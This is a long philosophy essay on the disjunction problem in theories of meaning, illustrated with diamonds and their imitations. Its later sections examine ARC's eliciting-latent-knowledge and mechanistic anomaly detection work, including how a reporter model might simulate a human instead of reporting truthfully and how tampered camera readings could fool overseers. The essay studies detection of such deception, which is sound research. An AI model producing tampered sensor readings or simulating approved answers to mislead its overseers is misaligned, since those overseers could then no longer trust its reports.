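Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander derive functions from natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. The encyclopedia's example for mental states is a population of rabbits, some of which have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs find fewer of these rabbits, so the neurons spread. Their function is to register dogs, so they represent dogs even when a fox sets them off. People learn the word "diamond" from one another rather than inheriting it, but they may have kept it because it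 helped them find diamonds. On that view, the stone in the window doesn't affect the meaning, because the word didn't survive by being applied to stones like that one.

Appealing to function settles some cases that appealing to normal conditions leaves open. Even in perfect light, an image on the retina helps cause the thought of a diamond, and a question about engagement rings may help cause it too. A function theorist can answer that the thought's function is not to register images or questions. Similarly, a column of mercury responds to both air pressure and temperature, and which it measures depends on its function.

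On a function account, mistakes can also outnumber correct uses. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that an animal loses much less by fleeing from a harmless animal than by failing to flee from a predator, so it may benefit from a state that often gives false alarms. The 510 mistakes among the 700 uses at a glance in the stone record are therefore no objection to the claim that "diamond" means diamond.

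### Who chooses the test

At a glance, all four kinds of stone in the record cause people to say "diamond", so normal conditions must include a better test than a glance. If that test is a thermal probe, which moissanite also passes, "diamond" means "diamond or moissanite". Dretske's definition gives the same result. When someone says "diamond" after a glance, the probability that the stone is a diamond is 190 in 700, or 27 percent. After the probe it is 200 in 220, or 91 percent, which is still below the probability of 1 that Dretske requires. The probability that the stone is either diamond or moissanite is then 1.

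A defender might accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who confuses foxes with dogs even under normal conditions may have no thought of dogs, only of the wider family that includes both. Perhaps a jeweller in 1997 who trusted his probe meant "diamond or moissanite". That would be easier to accept if he had had no better way to tell the two apart, but he could have used a magnifier.

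Whether normal conditions include the magnifier depends on what "normal" means. If normal conditions are the usual ones, a glance is enough, since most people who admire a ring never test it. If they are the conditions in which people judge well, we need to say what judging well is, and the obvious answer is calling diamonds and nothing else "diamond". Letting gem laboratories choose the conditions raises the same question again, because people trust the laboratories for being good at identifying diamonds.

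The most attractive option is to count every test that anyone could make. A gemmologist stops calling a stone a diamond when she learns that it is silicon carbide, but if she learns that it grew in a factory, she calls it a "laboratory-grown diamond". Her instruments reveal a difference from natural diamond in both cases, but only the first makes her withdraw the word. A causal theorist can treat this as a plain fact about how she is disposed to speak.

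If the meaning of "diamond" depends on what people would say after examinations they have not yet made, a better test reveals what the word already meant. A jeweller who called moissanite "diamond" in 1997 was then wrong even before anyone showed him the doubled facet edges. If the tests in use fix the meaning instead, a better test changes it, and the jeweller was right until the trade adopted a way of telling the two stones apart. This second view makes the meaning depend on familiar, observable conditions, but it also means that no one can discover that the whole trade has been making a mistake.

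### Fodor's objections

From 1984 onwards, Fodor's general objection to such theories was that their defenders had to know a word's meaning already to pick out the right conditions. We consider the thermal probe better than a glance because we know that "diamond" doesn't cover cubic zirconia. For the word "sparkler", used of any glittering stone, the probe would be useless and a well-lit room would be ideal. Someone who didn't know what either word meant couldn't tell which conditions suited which word.

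Even perfect conditions would leave more than one candidate for a word's meaning. Suppose that only diamonds cause the word "diamond" when people use both a probe and a magnifier. The word could then mean either "diamond" or "diamond under a probe and a magnifier", since the instruments also contribute to the result. On the second reading, a woman who calls her diamond a diamond at dinner, with no instruments present, has said something false. That is absurd, but the theorist has to exclude the second reading without assuming that the word is about the stone and the instruments are merely how people identify it.

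Fodor also asked why a meaning that holds in good conditions should hold in bad ones. Even if "diamond" means diamond at the jeweller's bench, a wider range of stones cause people to say "diamond" at the shop window. The word may therefore mean "diamond or cubic zirconia" there, in which case the buyer who calls a cubic zirconia a diamond is right.

Some expressions do change what they refer to in this way. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a public-safety system called Lockdown, whose output "safe" is about Oslo when the system is run in Oslo and about Stockholm when it is run in Stockholm. They ask what makes an output depend on its context like this. One reason to think that "diamond" doesn't is that people use it to record a verdict reached in good conditions so that others can rely on it in bad ones. A jeweller tests a stone at the bench and writes "diamond"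 on the ticket, and a customer relies on the ticket in a dim shop. The ticket would be useless if the word changed its meaning between the bench and the shop. This seems a good answer to Fodor, but it appeals to what the word is for, which Stampe's conditions alone do not explain.

Fodor objected to Dretske that learning has no clear end. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on a usage, if they ever do, and adults go on learning. But suppose that the apprentice does finish learning, then sees a cubic zirconia in the shop window and calls it a diamond. Dretske says that she is mistaken. Yet if she had seen the stone just before she finished, she would have called it a diamond then too. Cubic zirconia could therefore already trigger the response she had learned, and we could equally say that she had learned to recognise things that are either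 diamonds or cubic zirconias.

In Dretske's terms, the word carried the information that a stone was a diamond only because the teacher controlled which stones the pupil saw and how she saw them. The teacher did so because she wanted the pupil to learn about diamonds, but Dretske can't appeal to that wish without presupposing a thought about diamonds. He could say instead that only the stones the pupil actually met in training count, whatever the teacher's reasons. But the diamonds among them would also have shared other properties, perhaps coming from one safe and weighing less than two carats. The lessons alone don't determine which of their shared properties the pupil learned to recognise.

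### Dogs and things that look like dogs

A theory based on natural selection avoids this difficulty because selection has no intentions, but it faces another, which Fodor raised in 1989 and 1990. The rabbits' neurons respond to dogs and to anything else that looks like a dog, and rabbits that freeze at the sight of dog-lookalikes also leave more descendants. Selection favours the same neurons whether we describe them as registering dogs or dog-lookalikes, so we need a reason to say that their function is to register dogs and not dog-lookalikes.

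Millikan and Neander replied that the two descriptions do not explain the rabbits' success equally well. A rabbit benefits from freezing only when there is a real dog, because objects that merely look like dogs don't eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar objected in 1993 that "dog" is too specific for the best explanation, because the animal matters to the rabbit as a predator with certain characteristics, and its being a dog adds nothing to that.

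Function theorists have also reached different verdicts about similar animals. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes Nicholas Shea's treatment of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. On this account, the habit lasted because these things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed. Neander, in work from 2013 and 2017 that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, holds that a toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving things, because responding to those was how toads caught more flies. The two accounts can agree about the animals' entire history and still disagree about which part of it is the content.

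The disagreement affects what "diamond" means. If the content is whatever made a response worthwhile, as with Shea's frog, the word could mean diamond even though people respond to glitter. If the content is what people respond to, as with Neander's toad, the word would mean something like "colourless, glittering stone", so the buyer at the window would not be mistaken.

Shea's approach looks better here, but it needs a benefit that diamonds provide and fakes do not. A bride who wants her ring to glitter gets much the same benefit from a good cubic zirconia. An engineer who needs to carry heat away from a circuit can use diamond but not glass or cubic zirconia, although moissanite might also work. The clearest advantage of owning a diamond is its resale price, and someone who paid for a diamond but got moissanite will get less when she sells it. But buyers pay more for a stone because they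 believe it is a diamond, and a function that depends on their beliefs about diamonds can't explain how they came to have thoughts about diamonds.

Fodor also doubted that natural selection could shape individual thoughts. Selection may have produced larger brains, or a region devoted to faces, but if it had produced a separate mental state for each thing we think about, we would have innate ideas of cars and skyscrapers. A function for "diamond" would therefore have to come from learning, as Dretske supposed.

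### Training as a source of function

A neural network has no ancestors, so a theory that required biological evolution would imply that its states represent nothing. Landau and Keren discuss this problem using Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning creates by accident and that has none of the person's history. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as Swampman interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. A network might acquire functions in the same way.

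In training, a program calculates a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce it. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with natural selection, and hold that the function of an arrangement of connections is whatever it did to help reduce the loss. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the connections in the direction that lowers the loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

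A language model's goal depends on how it is trained. Models first learn to predict the next word of existing texts, and many are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Williams explains the difference with a model that outputs "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people keep writing "Warsaw". The model's answer is now wrong if its goal is to name the capital, but still right if its goal is to predict what people write. Training on text alone rewards probable words, whether or not they are true. Williams argues that human ratings can give a model the further goal of producing true answers, because raters reject some answers for being false.

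Baker and colleagues show how a task makes error possible. They imagine that a region of the brain responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, the region's activity represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong. But if the region's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. They also stress that it matters how the task is described. The texture of a wall is irrelevant to a rat that has to get through a maze, but may be relevant to a rat that has to find food, since the texture might allow it to climb out. Similarly, developers who train a network on photographs of stones can describe its task as identifying diamonds or as reproducing the labels. The same outputs count as correct under both descriptions unless a labeller has made a mistake.

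Machine training does avoid one of Fodor's objections to Dretske, because it often has a definite end, when the developers stop adjusting the connections. There are exceptions, such as the cancer detector Cappelen and Dever imagine, which continues to revise its categories in use. It might correct its makers' mistakes, arrive at a medically better category than cancer, or drift into tracking something of no interest. Cappelen and Dever doubt that every such case has a settled answer about what the detector's outputs mean. But the apprentice's problem remains even when training has a definite end. Developers can show the network a cubic zirconia just before they stop, without adjusting anything, and see whether it labels it "diamond". If it does, they can describe what it has learned either as recognising diamonds imperfectly or as recognising diamonds and cubic zirconias well.

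The network may also have learned something with no ordinary name. Cappelen and Dever describe a stop-sign detector that responds to a complicated property that most of the training photographs of stop signs have and most of the others lack. Small changes that a person would not notice can make such detectors fail. They point out that calling such a failure a misclassification assumes that the system was detecting stop signs. The problem resembles the dispute over dogs and dog-lookalikes, except that here nobody may be able to say what the lookalikes have in common.

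### Labels that include fakes

Suppose developers train a network on photographs of the 4,220 stones, using what people said at a glance as the labels. Most of the photographs labelled "diamond" then show cubic zirconia. Millikan and Neander's reply about the rabbits doesn't work here. That reply relies on the fact that dogs eat rabbits and dog lookalikes don't, so the difference between them affects which rabbits survive. In training, the loss depends on the label, so when a labeller has called a cubic zirconia "diamond", the network reduces its loss by agreeing, just as it does with a diamond.

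Human ratings have the same weakness. Williams's argument works for a rater who knows the capital of Poland, but a rater who mistakes a cubic zirconia for a diamond will penalise a network that corrects her. We need experiments to learn how networks respond to systematic mistakes like hers, but the training history alone doesn't single out diamond.

Cappelen and Dever consider the same difficulty in a credit-scoring system called SmartCredit. They propose that its output means "high risk" because its makers trained it on past borrowers labelled high or low risk and scored it on agreement with those labels. They then suppose that the programmer, Pat, wrongly labelled three borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The output means "high risk or one of A, B and C" if it stands for the property that everyone with that label actually shares, but "high risk" if it stands for the property Pat intended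 to mark.

Pat's intention gives the natural answer, and developers may be happy to use it in practice. But like any appeal to a labeller's intentions, it takes for granted what the labeller's thoughts are about. Without the intention, labellers' mistakes about cubic zirconia are harder to exclude than Pat's. A rule that ignored odd exceptions would discard Pat's mistakes, which concern three individuals, but cubic zirconia is a whole kind of stone, with its own chemistry, that a network could learn to recognise.

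Cappelen and Dever also consider a rule that would tolerate some mistakes, on which the output stands for the simplest property that agrees well with the labels. The stone record shows how this might work if each disagreement counts equally:

| Proposed meaning of the output | Disagreements with the 4,220 labels |
|---|---:|
| Diamond | 520 |
| Diamond or moissanite | 500 |
| Diamond, cubic zirconia or moissanite | 700 |
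| Any of the four kinds | 3,520 |

"Diamond or moissanite" agrees best with the glance labels, but it has only 20 fewer disagreements than "diamond", one for each moissanite, so a modest preference for simplicity would select "diamond". This is the most encouraging result for the repair on these labels, but it depends on moissanites being rare. If there were 2,000 moissanites, all labelled "diamond", the diamond-only reading would have 2,500 disagreements and "diamond or moissanite" would still have 500. A network that could predict each labeller's slips would have none, so if agreement mattered more than simplicity, the output would mean "what a labeller would call a diamond".

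The scoring method also matters. On the same labels, correlation favours "diamond, cubic zirconia or moissanite", while a count of disagreements does not. Cappelen and Dever compare two common ways of scoring a system that answers with probabilities. If a borrower is high risk and the system lowers its estimate of that from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty rises by less than 2 percent under the Brier score, which squares the error, and by 50 percent under the log-loss score, which uses logarithms. They imagine a system that is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. Depending on the score, its output might mean "high risk" or "either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk borrower of another sort". It would be strange if a programmer's choice between two formulas determined what an output was about, and they look for a further principle for choosing between the readings.

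We could look to the system's purpose. Cappelen and Dever list three candidates when they discuss how an output comes to make a claim about someone: what the designers intended, what helps the system survive, and the joint goal of the people and the system. For a stone detector, the designers' intention again presupposes thoughts about diamonds. Survival might mean staying in use, and a detector that accepts good fakes will stay in use as long as its customers can't tell. The joint goal is more promising, since a vault that protects a fake has failed its owner even if she never finds out. But we can call this a failure only because we know she wanted to protect a diamond.

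Their own principle is to prefer the reading that gives the system's users the most knowledge. Which reading does so depends partly on what the users want to do and partly on their surroundings. High risk is a good reason for refusing a loan, but "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" is not. Where speculators are common, however, the disjunctive reading may give users more knowledge, because the narrower one would often be false. Applied to a detector that accepts both diamond and moissanite, the principle might favour "diamond" in a town where moissanite is rare and "diamond or moissanite" in a town where it is common. The output could then change in meaning while the detector stayed the same, and a swindler who sold enough moissanite could make the output true of his stones.

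## The usual explanation as a standard for AI systems

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have tried to protect the diamond in their imaginary vault without first settling what "diamond" refers to. Paul Christiano set out the idea in late 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a sequel to the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Developers collect trusted cases, in which a diamond appears on camera and they are sure it is really there. They then look for the usual explanation (Christiano's "normal reason"), which is the mechanism that accounts for the diamond's appearance on camera across the trusted cases. When a diamond appears on camera in a new case, they ask whether the same explanation holds.

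The idea developed from an appendix to the 2021 report. People expect certain regularities, for example that an object usually falls when released, and Christiano and colleagues noticed that both of their reporters would give answers consistent with them. A direct translator would do so because the world model contains some structure that corresponds to the regularity, while a human simulator would do so because it looks for a consistent story to fit the images. If developers could trace why a reporter's answers were consistent, they might be able to tell which reporter they had. Christiano and colleagues were already most excited about this approach, though they admitted that they couldn't yet say what a "reason" was.

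### From the image to its explanation

The pattern to be explained is very specific. A predicted image of a diamond specifies millions of pixels, the views from different cameras agree, and the stone keeps its position and shape over time. ARC sets aside the "teleological" explanation that the model predicts all this because people trained it to match reality, where diamonds stay put. Once training is over, the strengths of the network's connections determine what it does, so it should be possible to explain its predictions from those strengths and the range of inputs, without mentioning how the network came about. This differs sharply from the function theories, which use a state's history to determine what it represents.

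The explanation will differ between models. A simple model might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic items with stable properties. A more detailed model might simulate light reflecting off atoms, with the diamond as one stable arrangement among many. Nobody expects to prove that such a simulation keeps diamonds in place. ARC wants a weaker kind of argument that further facts could overturn, but it had no adequate definition of one when Christiano wrote.

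Suppose that in the trusted cases the image stays the same because the cameras pick up light from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. A thief then replaces the diamond with a fake. The image still doesn't change, but only because the thief made sure the fake looked like the diamond. The arrangement of atoms has changed, so the usual explanation fails.

Christiano thinks the usual explanation would fail even if the thief left a replica that was correct to the position of every atom. The arrangement of atoms would be the same before and after the theft. But in the trusted cases it stays the same because ordinary disturbances are too small to alter it. The theft is an enormous disturbance, and it leaves the arrangement unaltered only because somebody planned it that way. He suggests that if a thief could somehow act so that the diamond went on appearing for the usual reason, we might as well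 define that action as not stealing the diamond.

### The formal problem

ARC states the problem for models in general. Let f be a function that gives a number for each input x, such as how strongly a model predicts that a diamond will appear on camera. On the trusted set D, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] is due to the reasons that explain the variation on D and how much to new ones.

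Suppose, for example, that f is the sum of two parts, g and h. On the trusted set, g averages 0.5 and h is always 0. In a new case, f is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the mean. If g is 0.9 and h is 0, all of that difference has a usual reason. If g is 0.5 and h is 0.4, none of it does. The output is the same in both cases, so one has to look inside the model to tell them apart. The input may not help either, because a model can handle a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

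In the disjunction problem, Fodor's argument for "S or T" used only the correlation between a symbol and its causes. One of the exercises that ARC suggests for testing its methods has the same form. Somebody asks a language model whether at least one of two statements is true, and it says yes. It may have said yes because it took the first statement to be true or because it took the second to be. The answer alone doesn't show which, but the mechanism behind it might.

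The trusted set may also contain a few bad cases, and ARC allows for them with a worst-case rule. Suppose that a diamond can appear on camera for N separate reasons, which have probabilities p₁, …, p_N on the trusted set. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones account for no more than a small fraction ε of the appearances. A set S of reasons is then "plausibly good" if

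Σₖ∈S pₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

In a new case, ARC considers every plausibly good set and treats the case as suspicious if even one set fails to explain why the diamond appears. ARC concedes that the explanations of real models won't divide so neatly, but hopes to extend the rule to them.

### The same stone and the same kind

The perfect replica shows that this standard is not a theory of what "diamond" means. A stone that matches a diamond atom for atom is a diamond by anybody's definition, even though the owner has lost the particular diamond she had. The table compares the two questions with the verdict that the usual explanation gives when the fact to be explained is that the image stays steady.

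| On the pedestal now | Is it the stone that was there before? | Is it a diamond? | Does the usual explanation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's diamond, undisturbed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cubic zirconia, after a swap | No | No | No |
| A replica correct to the atom, after a swap | No | Yes | No |
| A moissanite that the owner bought as a diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column matches the answer about the same stone in every row, but differs from the answer about diamond in two rows. The moissanite's atoms stay where they are and light reflects off them, so the stone still appears for the usual reason. The developers could truthfully tell the owner that nothing had happened to it.

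To identify the kind of stone, an explanation would have to cover something that depends on what the stone is made of, such as why it looks like a diamond. A detailed model might derive the look of the trusted stones from the way a carbon lattice bends light, whereas moissanite gets its look from silicon carbide. Whether these are different explanations depends on how much detail an explanation has to include, because "a clear crystal that bends light strongly" covers both. Another of ARC's exercises raises the same difficulty. A program draws pictures, and a detector responds when there is a square near the centre. Usually the program has drawn a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to fall in the right places. ARC wants to separate these cases, which have different causes, although the picture contains a square in both.

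### Chairs, miasma and strawberries

Christiano and colleagues had already applied this approach to some awkward words in 2021. In one example, a person asks an AI system whether a chair is the one she was sitting on a minute ago. The system models the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. Christiano and colleagues argue that it should still answer yes, because "it's the same chair" is her explanation for why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05, and the explanation is a good one. If somebody had replaced the chair with a lookalike, whether all at once or one tiny piece at a time, it would be wrong to tell her that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They don't try to solve the old puzzle of whether a chair replaced piece by piece is still the same chair. The implied rule is that a phrase applies to whatever in the world actually explains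 what the speaker uses the phrase to explain.

They apply this rule even to a word from a false theory. Imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, and an AI system whose model contains viruses. Ten guests at a party fall ill. If miasma is the only explanation these people have for such outbreaks, then the system should say that miasma was present, since the outbreaks have a real cause and "miasma" is the people's name for it. If someone had poisoned the guests, the system should not attribute the illness to miasma, although the people might.

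The naive causal standard would make "miasma" mean "virus or poison". Christiano and colleagues exclude the poison because it produces the same pattern only "by coincidence". That reason is convincing for a lone poisoner, but less so for a second cause that is itself common. Spoiled food, for example, can also make ten guests ill without anyone planning it. If people had blamed miasma for both sorts of outbreak for centuries, the rule would not settle whether the word referred to the virus or to both causes. Cubic zirconia is more like the spoiled food than the poison, since it prompts more of the at-a-glance uses in the stone record than diamond does. Many people would also prefer to say that miasma never existed. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy here, and say they would not count a case about miasma against a proposal, because the people's idea of it is too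 thin to support clear statements.

For a strawberry that an AI system has made from scratch, they suggest looking at its history. They don't require the system to say whether the object is a strawberry, because it may be unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. But a person can ask where it came from. Strawberries normally come from plants, which grew from the seeds of earlier plants, and so on back to plants that existed before the system did anything unusual. If the honest answer at some point is that the atoms came together in a way she can't understand, she knows that this strawberry has an abnormal history. This amounts to a rule of descent, which suits living things. It would wrongly exclude laboratory-grown diamonds, which gemmologists call diamonds even though they lack the usual history.

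A further example shows how detailed an explanation needs to be. When Bob picks a number between 1 and 10 and says "7", nobody expects a reason beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues would still accept "it was random" even if tiny machines in his neurons had influenced the choice. But when Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, people assume that he learned this and is reporting it honestly, even if they don't know how brains store facts. If a machine had taken over that part of his brain and supplied the answer, it would be false to say that he gave it because he had learned it at school. The explanation therefore has to respect the distinctions in the speaker's own account and no others. The same applies to people who talked about diamonds before anyone had heard of carbon. If they assumed that something unknown in the stone made it hard and bright, their case is like Bob naming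 the capital. If they meant only a certain look, their case is like Bob saying "7", and any material with that look would count as diamond.

### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues leave most such cases outside their main problem. They aim for what they call "narrow" elicitation, which requires correct answers only to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. A training method fails only if it produces a system that gives a clearly wrong answer even though it has the information to answer correctly. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake in its place is a central example of robbery, so a system must report it. They set aside the gradual replacement of the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one at a time over many years, because it is not a central example.

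They think this might be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If things are going well, there should be no doubt about whether people are alive and healthy, so any doubt means something has already gone wrong. People who are safe can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. The restriction also lets researchers look for clear failures without first agreeing on a theory of knowledge or meaning.

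In exchange, they give up the border cases that earlier writers on ontology identification often stressed, and any concept that people don't yet have. They also give up detecting influences on people's choices that those people could not tell from chance, and hope to deal with those influences some other way.

The restriction is a more serious limitation for the disjunction problem, because it assumes that we can recognise a clear case. In 1997, the question "Is this a diamond?", asked about a moissanite, had a clear answer only for someone who already knew that "diamond" doesn't cover silicon carbide. Christiano and colleagues come close to saying this. They expect each part of a person's model to correspond to some function of the machine's model, because both models describe the same reality. But they say in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify these functions, or even to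 say why they should exist.

### Moissanite in the trusted set

Like Stampe's good conditions and Dretske's learning period, the trusted set supplies the privileged cases that all the others have to match. ARC is better placed than Stampe or Dretske to answer Fodor's charge of circularity, because developers who want to guard a diamond can use everything they know about diamonds to choose their trusted cases. They also look for what *explains* the appearance of the trusted stones, which limits which of their shared properties count. The apprentice's diamonds may all have come from one safe and weighed less than two carats, but neither fact explains why they glitter. It doesn't matter that a fake would have produced the same response during training, provided the model would have reached that response in a different way.

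All of this assumes that the trusted set contains few or no fakes. Suppose that developers in 1997 had admitted every stone in the record that passed a thermal probe, which would have given them 220 stones, 20 of them moissanite. Suppose also that their model represents the two materials separately, giving two reasons why a trusted stone looks like a diamond, one covering 91 percent of the cases and the other 9 percent. If the developers trust the probe and set ε at 1 percent, a plausibly good set of reasons has to cover 99 percent of the cases, so it must include both reasons, and the next moissanite will count as usual. If they set ε at 10 percent, diamond is enough by itself, and they will flag the moissanite.

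The larger allowance also causes false alarms, however. Suppose that 20 of the 200 diamonds are yellow and that the model accounts for their look separately. Colourless diamonds and moissanites together make up 200 of the 220 stones, so the reasons that cover them are also plausibly good. The developers will then have to flag the next yellow diamond as well, because the rule treats a rare variety the same way as a rare fake. In ARC's more extreme example, ε is one in a billion and the model has a billion equally important ways of keeping objects in place. The developers could leave out any one of them, and a harmless case that relied on it would look suspicious. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, since developers could make ε smaller or have the system choose plans that rely on a more typical mixture of reasons. But a smaller ε only helps if the trusted set is clean enough to justify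 it.

If the developers had instead trusted the 700 uses at a glance, they would have wrongly accepted every cubic zirconia and flagged the diamonds. Diamonds account for 27 percent of those uses and cubic zirconias for 57 percent, so with ε at 30 percent, a plausibly good set could leave out the diamonds but not the cubic zirconias.

The accuracy of the cases depends partly on effort. Christiano and colleagues considered a target of one error in a billion for the labels used to train a reporter, and thought it might be achievable. They would let labellers abstain when unsure, train an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be wrong, and re-examine the few cases that had most influence on the result. These precautions should work well against slips. Mistaking moissanite for diamond in 1997 was a different sort of error, because a labeller who relied on a thermal probe would have had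 no reason to abstain. The critic could have helped only by pointing out that the stone might be moissanite or by suggesting a magnifier.

### When one explanation covers the fake as well

Ramana Kumar raised an objection that applies even if every trusted stone is a diamond. "The usual explanation" could mean two things. One is an explanation about the world, that there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras were working, and the model is good at predicting what they show. The other is an explanation about the model, that these connections, given inputs of this sort, produce these images. ARC's method tests the explanation about the model. Both explanations hold on the trusted set, but in a new case the one about the model might hold when the one about the world doesn't. This could happen if the part of the model that seemed to represent lasting objects did so only on the trusted cases,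 or if the model's nearest equivalent to "diamond" is a category that people would reject if they understood it.

ARC answered that the method doesn't depend on a single explanation. The worst-case rule applies to every partial explanation that covers the trusted cases. The method still works if some of these also cover the false case, as long as at least one does not. ARC also asked for a concrete example, including what would be happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed, and tentatively held that there wasn't one.

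This is a good answer if someone has swapped the stone, because the model presumably represents the swap somewhere, and an explanation of the trusted cases can leave out that part of the model. Kumar's point is stronger for a stone that was never a diamond. Suppose the model has one category for all clear, brilliant crystals, because predicting what a camera will show has never required a finer one. Every explanation of the trusted cases will then involve this category and so cover moissanite too. ARC could fairly reply that such a model doesn't represent the difference, so there is no knowledge of it to elicit. But then the usual explanation will be disjunctive whenever the model's own category is.

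A third possibility, between these two, is that the mechanisms differ but no practical test can show which is at work. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Almost every other number fails for some choice of a, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

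A number n passes the Fermat test for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and if, for each prime p that divides it, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets the second condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. The number 561 meets it because its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. One explanation therefore covers both primes and Carmichael numbers, and a more detailed one separates them, as with diamond and moissanite. Someone who learned what a prime is from numbers that pass the Fermat test would be in the same position as a jeweller who knew diamonds only by the thermal probe.

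Mathematicians now have better tests. If n is an odd prime, the only numbers whose squares leave the remainder 1 when divided by n are those that themselves leave 1 or n − 1. But 67 squared is 4,489, which leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 561, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for numbers like 67. ARC points out that there is no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to this one, and that people had no such test until the 1970s. A network might likewise learn the weaker test and never find the stronger one. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms without an efficient test to separate them, but he put only about a 20 percent chance on a general principle to that effect being both true and strong enough for ARC's purposes. If some pairs have no such test, rewarding a reporter for honesty won't help with them, because training can't teach a network a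 distinction that no efficient computation can make.

### Harmless surprises

The method may also flag cases where the diamond is safe. A diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the system stops a thief, or because the cameras no longer show what is there. If nobody attempted a theft in the trusted cases, a successful defence and a false image are both unusual reasons for the diamond to appear safe. ARC acknowledged from the start that its method might flag both.

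A former ARC researcher expects false alarms constantly, even when a burglar merely brings a somewhat different type of drill. Others at ARC expected them only in much more outlandish situations. The researcher adds that it is hard to say exactly what they disagree about, since nobody has a working algorithm whose verdicts they could compare. Words raise a similar difficulty. A diamond made of carbon-14 would also be new, and we can't tell from the phrase "the same explanation as usual" whether the difference matters.

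ARC answers that a system that could protect the diamond only in familiar ways might still be very capable, and that for some purposes it would be enough to have people examine each flagged case. Its main hope, described in an appendix, is to identify the diamond's safety by more than "the most common cause" of one reading. Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate sits under it. When the diamond is safe, both readings look right, whether nobody came or a thief came and failed. Both histories lead to the same event, the diamond's being safe, which then causes both readings. If the readings are false, the causal histories of the two readings don't meet at that event. ARC therefore proposes to look for the earliest point at which these causal histories overlap.

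In its formal version, an acceptable explanation must account for nearly all of the agreement between the two readings on the trusted set, and for each reading separately in the new case. Of the explanations that do both, the developers choose the one that accounts for the least of the agreement in the new case. After a successful defence, even this explanation must include the step from the defence to the diamond's safety, and that step explains why the readings agree. If the readings are false, an explanation can account for each of them without explaining why they agree, so the developers flag the case. ARC thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had put it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

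The appendix helps more with the distality problem than with the disjunction problem. ARC says that with one sensor, there is no way to distinguish the diamond's safety from other points on the causal path to the reading. A second sensor helps because the two paths meet at the pedestal, and neither the camera's image nor the plate's signal lies on both. But a moissanite of the right weight would also cause both readings, and the paths would meet at the moissanite. A magnifier would expose it, but the developers would know they needed one only if they already knew that moissanite doesn't count as diamond.

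ARC has since added the idea that false readings are fragile. They agree only because somebody made them agree, so removing part of what produced them should make the instruments contradict each other. The former researcher finds this clever but sees no worked-out connection to the search for explanations, and notes that such a test might flag an honest system that was defending its sensors against someone else. It would not expose a moissanite, because a moissanite is a real stone and its readings agree without anyone's interference.

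ARC often avoids defining what counts as unusual by working on a simpler problem. Developers train a fast model to do the same job as a slow model that they trust. An anomaly is then any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. For stones, this would be like defining a mistake as a disagreement with the best gem laboratory. That standard is definite, but it would still leave unexplained why the laboratory's word "diamond" excludes moissanite. The former researcher doubts that even this simpler problem is manageable. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as an exhaustive search of the game would, but it is hard to imagine matching up the parts of the two.

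### The programme in 2026

ARC's recent work is about explanation in general and has little to do with diamonds. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and observing the outputs. ARC conjectures that anything sampling can estimate can be estimated at least as well by an algorithm that exploits the network's structure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, suggests that the conjecture could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand networks from their internal workings.

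ARC has made progress on that goal. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (a simple type of network) with random connection strengths. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running it on any input. ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms. But a network with random connections has not learned to represent diamonds or anything else, so these results don't yet test the proposal for the vault.

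In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient, a tool for checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". The list also includes a mathematically well-defined function, which may be too slow to use, that scores how good outputs or perhaps states of the world are. In the vault example, the function would have to score a world in which the owner has a moissanite, so somebody would already have had to decide whether a moissanite was what she wanted.

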